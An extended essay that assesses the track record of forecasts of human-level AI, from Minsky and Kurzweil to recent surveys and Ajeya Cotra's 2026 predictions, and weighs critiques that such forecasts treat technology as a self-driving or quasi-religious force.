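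In 1961, Marvin Minsky, then 33, wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that researchers would substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation. Critics usually quote a 1970 Life magazine article instead, in which he predicts a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the reporter carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that his real view had been a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, a range too wide to be refuted or useful.

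The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated computing power, as Kurzweil did later. According to Vinge, most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. If Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is about right, a Chinese supercomputer reached that level in 2013, well within that range, but it did not think. Moravec's forecast is an early example of a good hardware forecast that gave no date for the software.

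Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has four years left to run. Its target is harder than Kurzweil's for 2029. He named fixed dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. In a 2003 note included in a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he called the range still reasonable. He also gave what he then considered the strongest objection, that programmers might never learn to organize hardware into a mind, even with enough of it. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same fixed improvement.

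These men were not typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human level within 20 years, 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent, the largest group, correctly expected it to take more than 50. Muehlhauser notes that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. He also thinks the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, and he knows of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. The familiar claim that experts have promised thinking machines in every decade since the 1960s therefore partly reflects which experts people remember.

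### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The most cited study of such forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year for which a forecaster gave even odds, or the median answer of a survey. A survey of dozens of people therefore counts no more than one journalist's guess. If a forecaster dated only superintelligence or some partial form of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

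The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. But 34 of the 95 forecasters, or 36 percent, predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years from when they were writing. A popular explanation is that forecasters choose a date near enough to make their work seem important but too far away to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence of this habit. Kurzweil doesn't fit it well, since he chose a date 30 years away and has kept it now that it is within three years.

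Armstrong and Sotala's most striking claim, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error. Her main clue, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, was that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed that a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data led to the false conclusion. The study therefore gives no evidence either way on whether experts do better. The figure of 34 in 95 is unaffected because it doesn't depend on how the sample is split.

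Much of the sample also comes from a few sources. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted from a version of the same collection, five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who talked on the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection moved in the same circles, so it may reflect the views of those circles more than views in AI research.

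Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect bad forecasts, which the error does not affect. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. People predicting when AI will arrive have almost none of these advantages. The difficulty also depends on whether the remaining progress requires only "grind", meaning work and money, or new insight. People predict grind fairly well but insight badly. The paper's example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody could say when a proof would come.

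Forecasters who extrapolate hardware trends assume that steady work will produce AI, so they have to show that no new insight is needed. Kurzweil did address this problem, arguing that brain scans would supply the insight. In their later study of famous predictions, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that explicit models do better than expert judgment, and that every kind of AI prediction should express more uncertainty. These conclusions favor Kurzweil's use of formulas but count against his confidence in them.

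### Do forecasters date AI to save themselves?

A less flattering explanation is that forecasters are afraid of dying. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in 1993 called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked up people who publicly predicted that they would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy.

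The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave this account from memory in a book quoted in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, who writes The Technium, collected singularity predictions to repeat the exercise and named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that most favorable predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's lifetime.

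Kelly's evidence is thin. In his chart, only about half of the forecasters, not most, would live to see the singularity, even on the generous assumption that they all live to 100. On that assumption, a 45-year-old can name any year in the next 55 and fit the law. Anybody who says "twenty years" out of habit will usually fit it too, without considering when they will die.

In Maes's more specific version, the predicted dates cluster around the end of the forecaster's life. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions they studied, and only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero, between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If people chose dates near the end of their own lives, 60-year-olds would predict a much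 shorter wait than 30-year-olds, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

Maes may still have been right about her colleagues. AI Impacts points out that she studied predictions of mind uploading, which could save the predictor from death, as human-level AI alone would not. Kurzweil's forecasts fit this distinction. At 51, he published 2029 as his date for human-level AI. He will be 81 that year, and he has not changed the date. But he has moved his date for longevity escape velocity, on which his own survival might depend, from 2011 to 2032. One man's record can't establish a law, but wishful thinking seems to explain his medical dates better than his date for AI.

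### What good forecasters do differently

Dan Luu, who scored Kurzweil at 7 percent, took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them himself. Kurzweil's peers did about as badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent, although he had interviewed more than 150 scientists and argued that this set his forecasts apart from the narrow views of individuals. Patrick Dixon, a British futurist, scored 10 percent. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were mostly too vague to grade, though Luu says Toffler tended to declare trends unstoppable just before they stopped. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found the same vagueness in past forecasting exercises.

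For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as good forecasters. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, scored 50 percent, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent. The early leaders of Microsoft gave few dates but were remarkably accurate about which technologies would matter. Luu concludes that good forecasters know a field in depth and learn from their errors, while poor ones apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they know only superficially and never seriously study their misses.

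This is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it. Luu admits that choosing the second group from memory may have biased the result, and people remembered as good forecasters will naturally score well. Caplan's 100 percent score also comes mostly from betting against other people's rash predictions, which takes good judgment but no vision of the future. Kurzweil's record does give Luu's view some support. Kurzweil had built speech-recognition software himself, and his predictions about speech and translation have been much better than those about medicine.

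Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, judged futurists more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in whether such forecasts deserve attention. The research group Arb graded predictions for him, taken from the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. All the predictions were about events at least 30 years ahead.

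The next table leaves out undecided verdicts, as Karnofsky does, and applies the same formula to the verdicts Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions. "Difficult" predictions are those that Arb's graders thought went beyond the trends of the time.

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Share right | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 30 or more | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 30 or more | 47% | 58% |
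| Heinlein | 30 or more | 32% | 6% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 10 | 48% | not graded |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | 20 | 27% | not graded |

On this rough comparison, Kurzweil did about as well over ten years as Asimov and Clarke did over thirty or more. Over twenty years, he did slightly worse than Heinlein, whom Karnofsky calls unserious. The graders and rules differed, and Kurzweil may have made bolder predictions. Still, Kurzweil had a theory of technological change, so he should have done better than novelists for whom prediction was a sideline.

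Some of the novelists' correct predictions are impressive. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected cars to hover. Arb's difficulty ratings for the novelists' predictions are guesses made in hindsight. Most of the predictions had no dates, so Arb usually assigned them the author's average time horizon. Its grades can therefore show that a writer foresaw video calls, but they are weak evidence that he foresaw when they would arrive.

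Karnofsky's best point is that a forecaster can be overconfident without being ignorant. He cites a review that judged about 45 percent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a celebrated book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Muehlhauser thinks the two men presented their forecasts as 90 to 95 percent certain. If he is right, they knew something about the future but were accurate only about half as often as they claimed. Much the same seems true of Kurzweil.

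### Sceptics on the same scale

Brooks has done more than any other sceptic to make his forecasts checkable. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicts that each development will happen by a given year, no earlier than a given year, or not in his lifetime. In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he finds that the predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

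He has been right about machines that move. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that carries a package from a van into a house before 2025, and by 2026 none had. Critics called him a pessimist for saying electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, but the share was under 8.5 percent in the first nine months of 2025.

But "no earlier than" predictions are relatively safe, because they can fail only if something happens too soon. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2040" beside every invention would have a nearly perfect score today. Kurzweil usually predicts that something will happen by a certain year, so slow progress counts against him and in favor of Brooks. To his credit, Brooks marks himself down when the year passes and nothing has happened, although the prediction as worded has not failed.

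Brooks's most celebrated hit would count as a miss if it were judged as strictly as critics judge Kurzweil's predictions. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that researchers had already published. He counts large language models, which took off in 2023 and use a design from a 2017 paper. The timing is excellent, but language models are deep learning, and Brooks describes them in the same review as the same sort of networks with many more layers. He also says he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models.

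He grades another of his predictions too strictly. He expected companies to deploy a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025, and he marks this as a miss because language models retain nothing beyond their input text. But ChatGPT has been able to store notes about its users between conversations since 2024, so a lenient grader would count the prediction as correct.

Earlier sceptics had mixed records, depending mostly on whether they doubted the machines and methods of their day or all possible machines. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the AI researchers of his day, and Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct and impressive in hindsight. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had doubts about the computers he knew. He said in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component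 has an easily described job and the work is spread over whole groups of them. Today's neural networks operate this way, though they run on chips of a more conventional design. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in the same year that translation takes intuition, which computers can't have, but tourists now rely on translation software every day. His claim was about all possible machines, as was Mitchell Kapor's in his bet with Kurzweil.

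AI researchers as a group have also been too sceptical about some things. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates researchers gave in a 2016 survey with what happened. The researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs and give good answers to open-ended questions by 2026, but it did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, which had not happened when Asterisk made the comparison. Like Kurzweil and almost everyone else, they expected robots' manual skills to improve faster than they did.

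### Recent forecasts and how they have moved

The most discussed recent forecast is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, calls it masterful as a vivid story but "dead on arrival" as a scientific analysis, because it assigns no probabilities to its steps and does not seriously examine alternatives. He concedes that the scenario's prediction of error-prone "stumbling agents" for mid-2025 came true.

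His complaint about probabilities matters because a long scenario can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a 35 percent chance. A scenario with dates is easy to check, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who was lead author of "AI 2027", already thought 2028 more likely than 2027 when it was published, and by late 2025 he was saying "around 2030".

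Larger groups had moved the other way. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047. This forecast is conditional, because respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the 2023 survey were also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, but the combined forecast was 2116. The change in wording made a 69-year difference, which is a good reason not to rely on either date.

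In 2026, AI advanced faster than at least one careful forecaster expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines, made ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she gave one task about an 80 percent chance and a harder one 20 percent. She graded the predictions in mid-August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

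| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Planning | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
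| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest on sale | Probably done | Make a text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

Probabilities allow fairer grading than a bare percentage of hits. If Cotra's odds were right, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by December 31. By August it had completed three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, with four and a half months to go. Her odds look good, or slightly too cautious. Ten predictions are too few to say more, and some of the verdicts are as debatable as those on Kurzweil's predictions. The two models gave different verdicts on the birthday party, and the verdict on the mathematics paper depends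 on whether the proof is enough or the AI must also explain it well.

Cotra concludes that the milestones arrived 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected, and that progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations. In January, several people whose views she respects had told her that she was probably too optimistic about AI's abilities. She doesn't automatically move her larger forecasts earlier, because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. One of those forecasts is for "parity", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human technical staff than its AI agents. A company could know it had reached parity even if others still disagreed about what AGI means.

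## The objection that AI is treated as a god-like first mover

Many critics of Kurzweil and his fellow forecasters care less about anybody's score than about what the forecasts present as the cause of change. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasters describe "technology" or "AI" as the thing that advances, accelerates and arrives.
2. Technology changes only because people pay for it, build it, buy it and regulate it.
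3. The forecasts therefore leave out the real causes of change and the people responsible for it.

In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) writes that both enthusiasts and doomsayers tend to presume that general AI is inevitable and "ascribe to it a divine status", as if it evolved independently of anyone's agenda. He attributes its development instead to corporations seeking authority over social life and rich executives hoping to escape death. He asks who would be allowed to become gods by merging with machines, and who would choose them. He finds that the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the investor Peter Thiel and Kurzweil do not address these questions.

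Davis describes many enthusiasts accurately, but many people who warn of danger think AI development can be stopped. In 2023 a group of scientists and others called for a moratorium, although Slaughter (2024) notes in *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma* that the call did nothing to slow research or investment. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make their forecast conditional on a human decision to build superhuman AI, and they want an international agreement to stop anyone from doing so.

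The wording of a forecast also doesn't prove that the forecaster treats AI as a first mover. People say that the price of wheat rose without imagining that wheat sets its own price. Similarly, "AI will arrive by 2029" may just be shorthand for what thousands of people will do. The critic has to show that forecasters reason as if AI will arrive without those people's work.

A simple check is to rewrite the forecast with people as its subject. "Computing will keep getting cheaper" becomes "chipmakers will keep cutting the cost of computing as long as customers pay them to". The prediction is the same, except that it now includes a condition that was missing. Kurzweil's remark about a time when technology "takes full control of its own progression" is much harder to rewrite this way, because it leaves people no role.

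### How "technology" became a thing that acts

The word "technology" makes this mistake easy. The cultural historian Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, traces how its meaning changed. In the seventeenth century it meant a branch of learning about the practical arts, and the founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still used it in roughly that sense in 1861. Influential American writers began to use it for the practical arts themselves, as a whole, only around 1900, and it did not become popular until the 1930s.

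By then the typical invention was no longer a single machine. A railroad needed a company, investors, trained workers and a timetable as well as engines and tracks. Marx thinks people had no name for such combinations until they began to use "technology", which made the many people and objects involved sound like one thing.

Ideas about progress had changed too. Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson valued inventions as a means to a freer and more just society, and Franklin refused a patent on his stove because he wanted it to serve others. In 1847 Senator Daniel Webster gave a speech to open a stretch of railroad in New Hampshire. Marx argues that Webster now saw the railroad as progress itself rather than a means to it. Webster also said that the future was "known only to Omniscience", which is close to Vinge's idea of a horizon past which nobody can predict events.

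Marx calls the underlying error reification, which means treating a set of relations between people as if it were an object. The Frailest Thing's *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Technology?* quotes his warning that a reified idea acquires a "phantom-objectivity", so nobody notices the people behind it. In an earlier version of his essay, quoted in Humanist's *technology personified*, he argues that "technology" is especially prone to this because people associate the word with tools and machines, which really are objects.

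Historians often write that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and "set off the Great Migration" of Black farm workers to northern cities. This is Marx's best example, from a passage reprinted in The New Atlantis. He objects that it credits a machine with the power to alter history and draws attention away from the social and economic relations that caused the upheaval. The claim also gets the dates wrong, since the migration began in the 1910s and manufacturers did not sell mechanical pickers in large numbers until the 1940s. A historian who had to say which landowners bought the machines, and when, would probably have noticed the error.

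It would be just as wrong to say that the machine made no difference, since it later let landowners manage without most of their pickers. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner calls the view that only the social system matters "a needed corrective" to naive determinism. But he thinks that, taken literally, this view implies that technical things do not matter at all.

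### Winner on technology out of control

Technological determinism combines two claims, that technology drives social change and that technology develops by its own logic. A person can accept one without the other. For example, somebody might believe that the steam engine changed almost everything about English life and also that James Watt and his investors could have decided not to build it. The first-mover objection concerns only the second claim.

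Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines that claim at length. He uses "autonomous technology" for any view that technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". He calls the idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, but he found it in the work of sober people such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, so he wanted to know what made it so believable.

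The French sociologist Jacques Ellul held one of the purest versions of this view. He argued that each technical advance makes several others possible, so that technical progress multiplies in a geometric progression and individual inventors hardly matter. Ellul published this idea decades before Kurzweil's similar law of accelerating returns, although he was appalled by what Kurzweil celebrates. Winner accepts that something like this pattern exists but sees nothing mysterious in it. He describes what Ellul calls the self-augmentation of technology as "a reflection of the ongoing work of thousands of individuals", whom society pays and honors for that work.

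Winner is harsher on writers who describe machines as evolving the way species do, such as Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote that "the Tool we have invented is our successor". Such writers begin with categories that include machines and later machines but no people making decisions, and then announce that people have become unimportant. Winner says their main discovery "turns out to be something they had assumed in the first place".

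The objection applies to Kurzweil's chart of 49 calculators and computers. The chart plots computation per dollar by year, so a human decision could show up only as a bend in the curve. Kurzweil answers that the curve ran smoothly through the Depression and two world wars. This shows that the trend can survive a great deal of turmoil. But no major government tried to stop computing in those years, and several spent heavily on it during the Second World War, so the chart can't show what would have happened if they had tried to stop it.

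Yet Winner does not think that pointing to the people involved settles the matter. He describes the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought the first one for fishing trips. Herders soon found they could do the yearly roundup in a single fast operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to their animals, and the tame reindeer went wild again. Fewer calves were born, perhaps because the chases exhausted pregnant females. Many families could not afford machines and fuel and had to give up herding, and a fairly equal society quickly became unequal.

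The Skolt Sámi chose the snowmobile, but none of them chose the changes that followed. This is a serious problem for critics who argue that people control technological change because people carry it out. Winner uses the term technological drift for many separate decisions adding up to an outcome that nobody intended. He writes of supertankers and the oil spills they cause that "we do not remember having been consulted". A forecaster may therefore be right that nobody controls the direction of technological change, even if technology doesn't direct itself.

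Winner blames part of this on inattention. In a later essay, he says people "willingly sleepwalk" through changes that remake the conditions of their lives. They also adjust their aims to suit the tools they have, which he calls "reverse adaptation". An excerpt at Mars Hill Audio connects this idea with a remark by the sociologist Robert K. Merton that technique turns means into ends. The herders, for example, ended up having to earn cash to keep their machines running. But people can start paying attention, so Winner's account leaves more room for choice than Ellul's.

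### Competition without a will

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes strong determinism from a weak form, in which society influences technology but technical momentum counts for more. The weak form doesn't assume that technology moves itself or that people are sleepwalking. Jedlička draws on Winner and on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who has proposed a possible source of this momentum.

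Dafoe's explanation is military and economic competition. Suppose two countries are equally rich. One adopts a powerful technology and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other refuses it and grows by 1 percent. After 50 years the first country's economy is almost 2.7 times as large, and it can afford a much larger army. The second country may then copy the first, fall under its influence or lose a war to it. Whichever happens, most of the world ends up using the technology. Technologies can therefore spread through competition without having a will, somewhat as traits spread through natural selection.

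On this view, people decide every step, but some decisions are freer than others. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. This is good support for Dafoe, and equally good support for the critics' premise that technology spreads through people, since competition has this effect by changing what leaders decide.

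Individual inventors have felt the same pressure. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that he and his colleagues could not suppress their new science. He feared that if they tried, its development would pass to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Vinge similarly argues that outlawing automation merely hands it to somebody else, and neither man attributes desires to the technology.

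An outcome can be likely even if almost nobody wants it. Suppose twenty companies could each build a dangerous machine, and each has a 90 percent chance of deciding against it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty hold back is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent, so somebody will probably build it. The chance that all hold back rises to 73 percent if only three companies are able to build the machine, and to 90 percent if all twenty are bound by one agreement that has a 90 percent chance of holding. The companies are equally cautious in each case, so the difference comes from how many there are and whether they can act together, and governments can influence both.

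History offers some evidence that societies can leave a technology unused. Winner points out that in antiquity Hero of Alexandria built a working steam toy and a cart that ran on wooden rails, but nobody built an industry on either. People used the cart only to wheel a god onto the stage in plays. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects other premodern cases in which societies took surprisingly different technical paths, and argues that the possible paths are "broader and more numerous than we'd naively assume". These cases are weaker evidence about the present, because ancient states were less exposed to distant rivals than modern ones are. Winner notes that China opposed modern machinery in the nineteenth century, and that development there could not begin until foreign powers or upheaval at home had overcome the opposition.

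A more recent example is the moratorium that molecular biologists declared in 1974 on some DNA experiments. Winner, writing soon afterwards, called it the first in memory and "predictably" short-lived, since the scientists decided in 1975 that existing safeguards were adequate. He took it as a sign of how hard it is to stop research. But leading researchers in the field did stop by agreement, and they resumed because they had changed their minds about the danger.

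Dafoe thinks that both sides can be right at different scales, which resolves much of the disagreement. Slaughter writes that Silicon Valley's rise "was never inevitable" and would have met strong opposition in a different culture. He may well be right about one region and the habits of its companies, but that doesn't mean the world could easily have done without computers, because other places would have had strong reasons to make them. Forecasts of AGI fall between these two scales. They concern a very general ability, which favors Dafoe, but they give dates only a few years away, and over such a short period the decisions of a few companies and governments can easily affect whether they come true.

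Jedlička objects that recent scenarios of AI catastrophe contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides toward disaster and nobody organizes against it. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through. One of the models he criticizes, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a singularity, explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička finds this assumption unrealistic. It is unrealistic as a prediction, but the model's designers stated it openly, which most forecasters don't do.

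### From cosmic purpose to a coming wave

Competition can't justify everything Kurzweil has written. Fisher and Severini point out that he extends his law back to the beginning of the universe and describes a steady growth of order that he calls "the ultimate story of our world". He treats this growth as the purpose of technological change, and in 2001 he called the singularity our "destiny". The critics are right here, because no amount of evidence about the doubling time of computer chips could show that the universe has a purpose.

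Kurzweil has an answer to the charge that he treats machines as an outside power. In November 2026 he told Fortune that people had put language and purpose into machines: "It did not come from Mars. We created that." He sees AI as a way for people to expand who they are, so in his view technology and humanity are not separate, and one cannot be driving the other.

Kurzweil's reply answers the claim that he has forgotten where machines come from, but it answers the claim about responsibility less well. "We" includes the chief executive who orders a data center, the neighbor who objects to it and the Skolt Sámi family that never wanted a snowmobile, so it identifies the people responsible no better than "technology" does. Two sentences later, he drops people as the subject and says that "it will expand exponentially".

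In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, avoids Kurzweil's cosmic language and keeps his distance from the singularity movement, but Fisher and Severini find that he shares most of the movement's conclusions. He expects growth in computer hardware to become exponential growth in technology generally, to continue indefinitely and to be almost impossible to control. He sometimes treats this growth as a built-in property of technology and sometimes explains it by demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Fisher and Severini conclude that he avoids Kurzweil's idea of a purposeful universe only by turning technology into a "Promethean monolith" with a fate of its own, replacing metaphysics with "a reified metaphor".

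Suleyman does what the critics ask for when he writes about demand, costs and incentives, although his metaphor of a wave does suggest that nobody caused it and that people can only brace themselves. He also ends the book with ten steps toward containing the technology, which suggests he doesn't think its path is fixed. In the Fortune article he says that AI systems are not conscious and that "that is how they must remain", so he evidently thinks developers have a choice about what they build. The fair criticism is the narrower one that he presents rapid progress as certain, when the incentives he lists only make it likely.

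Fisher and Severini extend their suspicion to more careful forecasters. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied instead on surveys of experts, concluding from them that human-level AI would probably arrive by the middle of the century. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized, and in the more recent survey only 31 percent of the people invited had answered. Fisher and Severini think that belief in the singularity may have entered Bostrom's book through the survey respondents. This worry is reasonable, but it can't fully explain the result, because respondents to the much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2047.

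They also argue that anyone who says AGI is coming carries a heavy burden of proof. Such a person has to show that intelligence without biology is possible and that people could recognize it, that history follows a steady long-term pattern, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They say that being certain of all this takes "a sort of faith in technology".

The burden is real for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast but much lighter for one that reaches only to 2029. Machines now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so it is hard to maintain that intelligent work requires a biological brain. A three-year forecast also depends on recent progress continuing for a few more years, which may or may not happen, rather than on faith or a law of history.

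### The religious reading

Kurzweil invites comparison with religion. Fisher and Severini report that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied "Not yet". In *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes the spread of intelligence from Earth as the universe "waking up".

Aristotle's unmoved mover causes motion by being the end toward which other things strive, as an object of desire moves the person who wants it. A god that people and machines have yet to build could be a first mover in this sense, even though it would come at the end of the chain of causes. Kurzweil gives his awakened universe a similar role when he calls it the purpose of everything that came before. The comparison therefore fits his claims about purpose rather well, but it doesn't fit his charts, which show one generation of machines helping people to build the next.

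Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, had already described evolution as moving toward an end of this kind. He expected minds to converge on what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. The historian Michael Bess groups Kurzweil with Teilhard and the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel in *Appendix L*, a supplement to his book on human enhancement. Bess argues that all three see history as an acorn growing into an oak. He objects that nobody could confirm or refute such a story without standing outside history to see the whole of it.

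Bess also thinks that Kurzweil lacks a sense of tragedy. He argues that people who remember how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in October 1962 should be slow to say that humanity has a glorious destiny. Bess concludes that people "probably have no fixed destiny at all". The objection to an untestable story is sound, but it does not apply to Kurzweil's dated forecasts, since anybody can check in 2030 whether he was right about 2029.

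Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. He calls the ideas of Kurzweil and Moravec "Apocalyptic AI" and argues that they borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarize the thesis in four parts:

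- The world is divided in two, with mind, machine and software on one side and body, biology and hardware on the other.
- People suffer because their biological minds learn slowly and die.
- A glorious new world of computation will put an end to this.
- People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Even the timetable is similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world passes away and a new Jerusalem appears. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to produce a paradise on Earth and then replace biological life.

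The resemblance is too close to be an accident, but it does not make the forecast false. The big bang theory resembled a religious account of creation, and it was right. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The religious comparison also fits almost any forecast, so it does not help to decide which one is right. Optimists can be said to promise heaven, pessimists to preach doom, and forecasters who move their dates to be waiting for a delayed second coming.

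The objection is more useful as a reason to look for wishful thinking. People who hope to be saved from death may well judge the evidence generously. Armstrong and Sotala's data showed no sign of this in forecasts of human-level AI in general, but Kurzweil has repeatedly postponed his date for longer lives, which is consistent with wishful thinking. Davis compares futurists with Harold Camping, an American preacher who predicted the end of the world for May 2011 and then recalculated it for October. The comparison is fair for Kurzweil's medical dates but not for his date for human-level AI, which he has never moved.

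Other critics say that belief in the singularity rests on faith, whatever exactly believers expect. In a 2012 book chapter, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that neither logical argument nor observation supports the belief well enough, so those who hold it are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They do not conclude that the singularity won't happen. In 2012, their description fit people who were certain that an intelligence explosion would happen. It fits fewer people now, because AI systems already help to improve their successors and researchers can measure how much. Anyone who regards an intelligence explosion as certain is still going beyond the evidence.

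In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan (2025) worries more about power than about faith. When he debated Kurzweil in 2008, he thought the singularity movement was a harmless joke, in which people too clever to worship God worshipped technology. He stopped seeing it as a joke when ChatGPT appeared and some of the world's richest men adopted versions of its ideas. Horgan recommends *More Everything Forever* (2025), in which the astrophysicist Adam Becker examines the hopes for superintelligence, immortality and space colonies, and the motives of the people who promote them.

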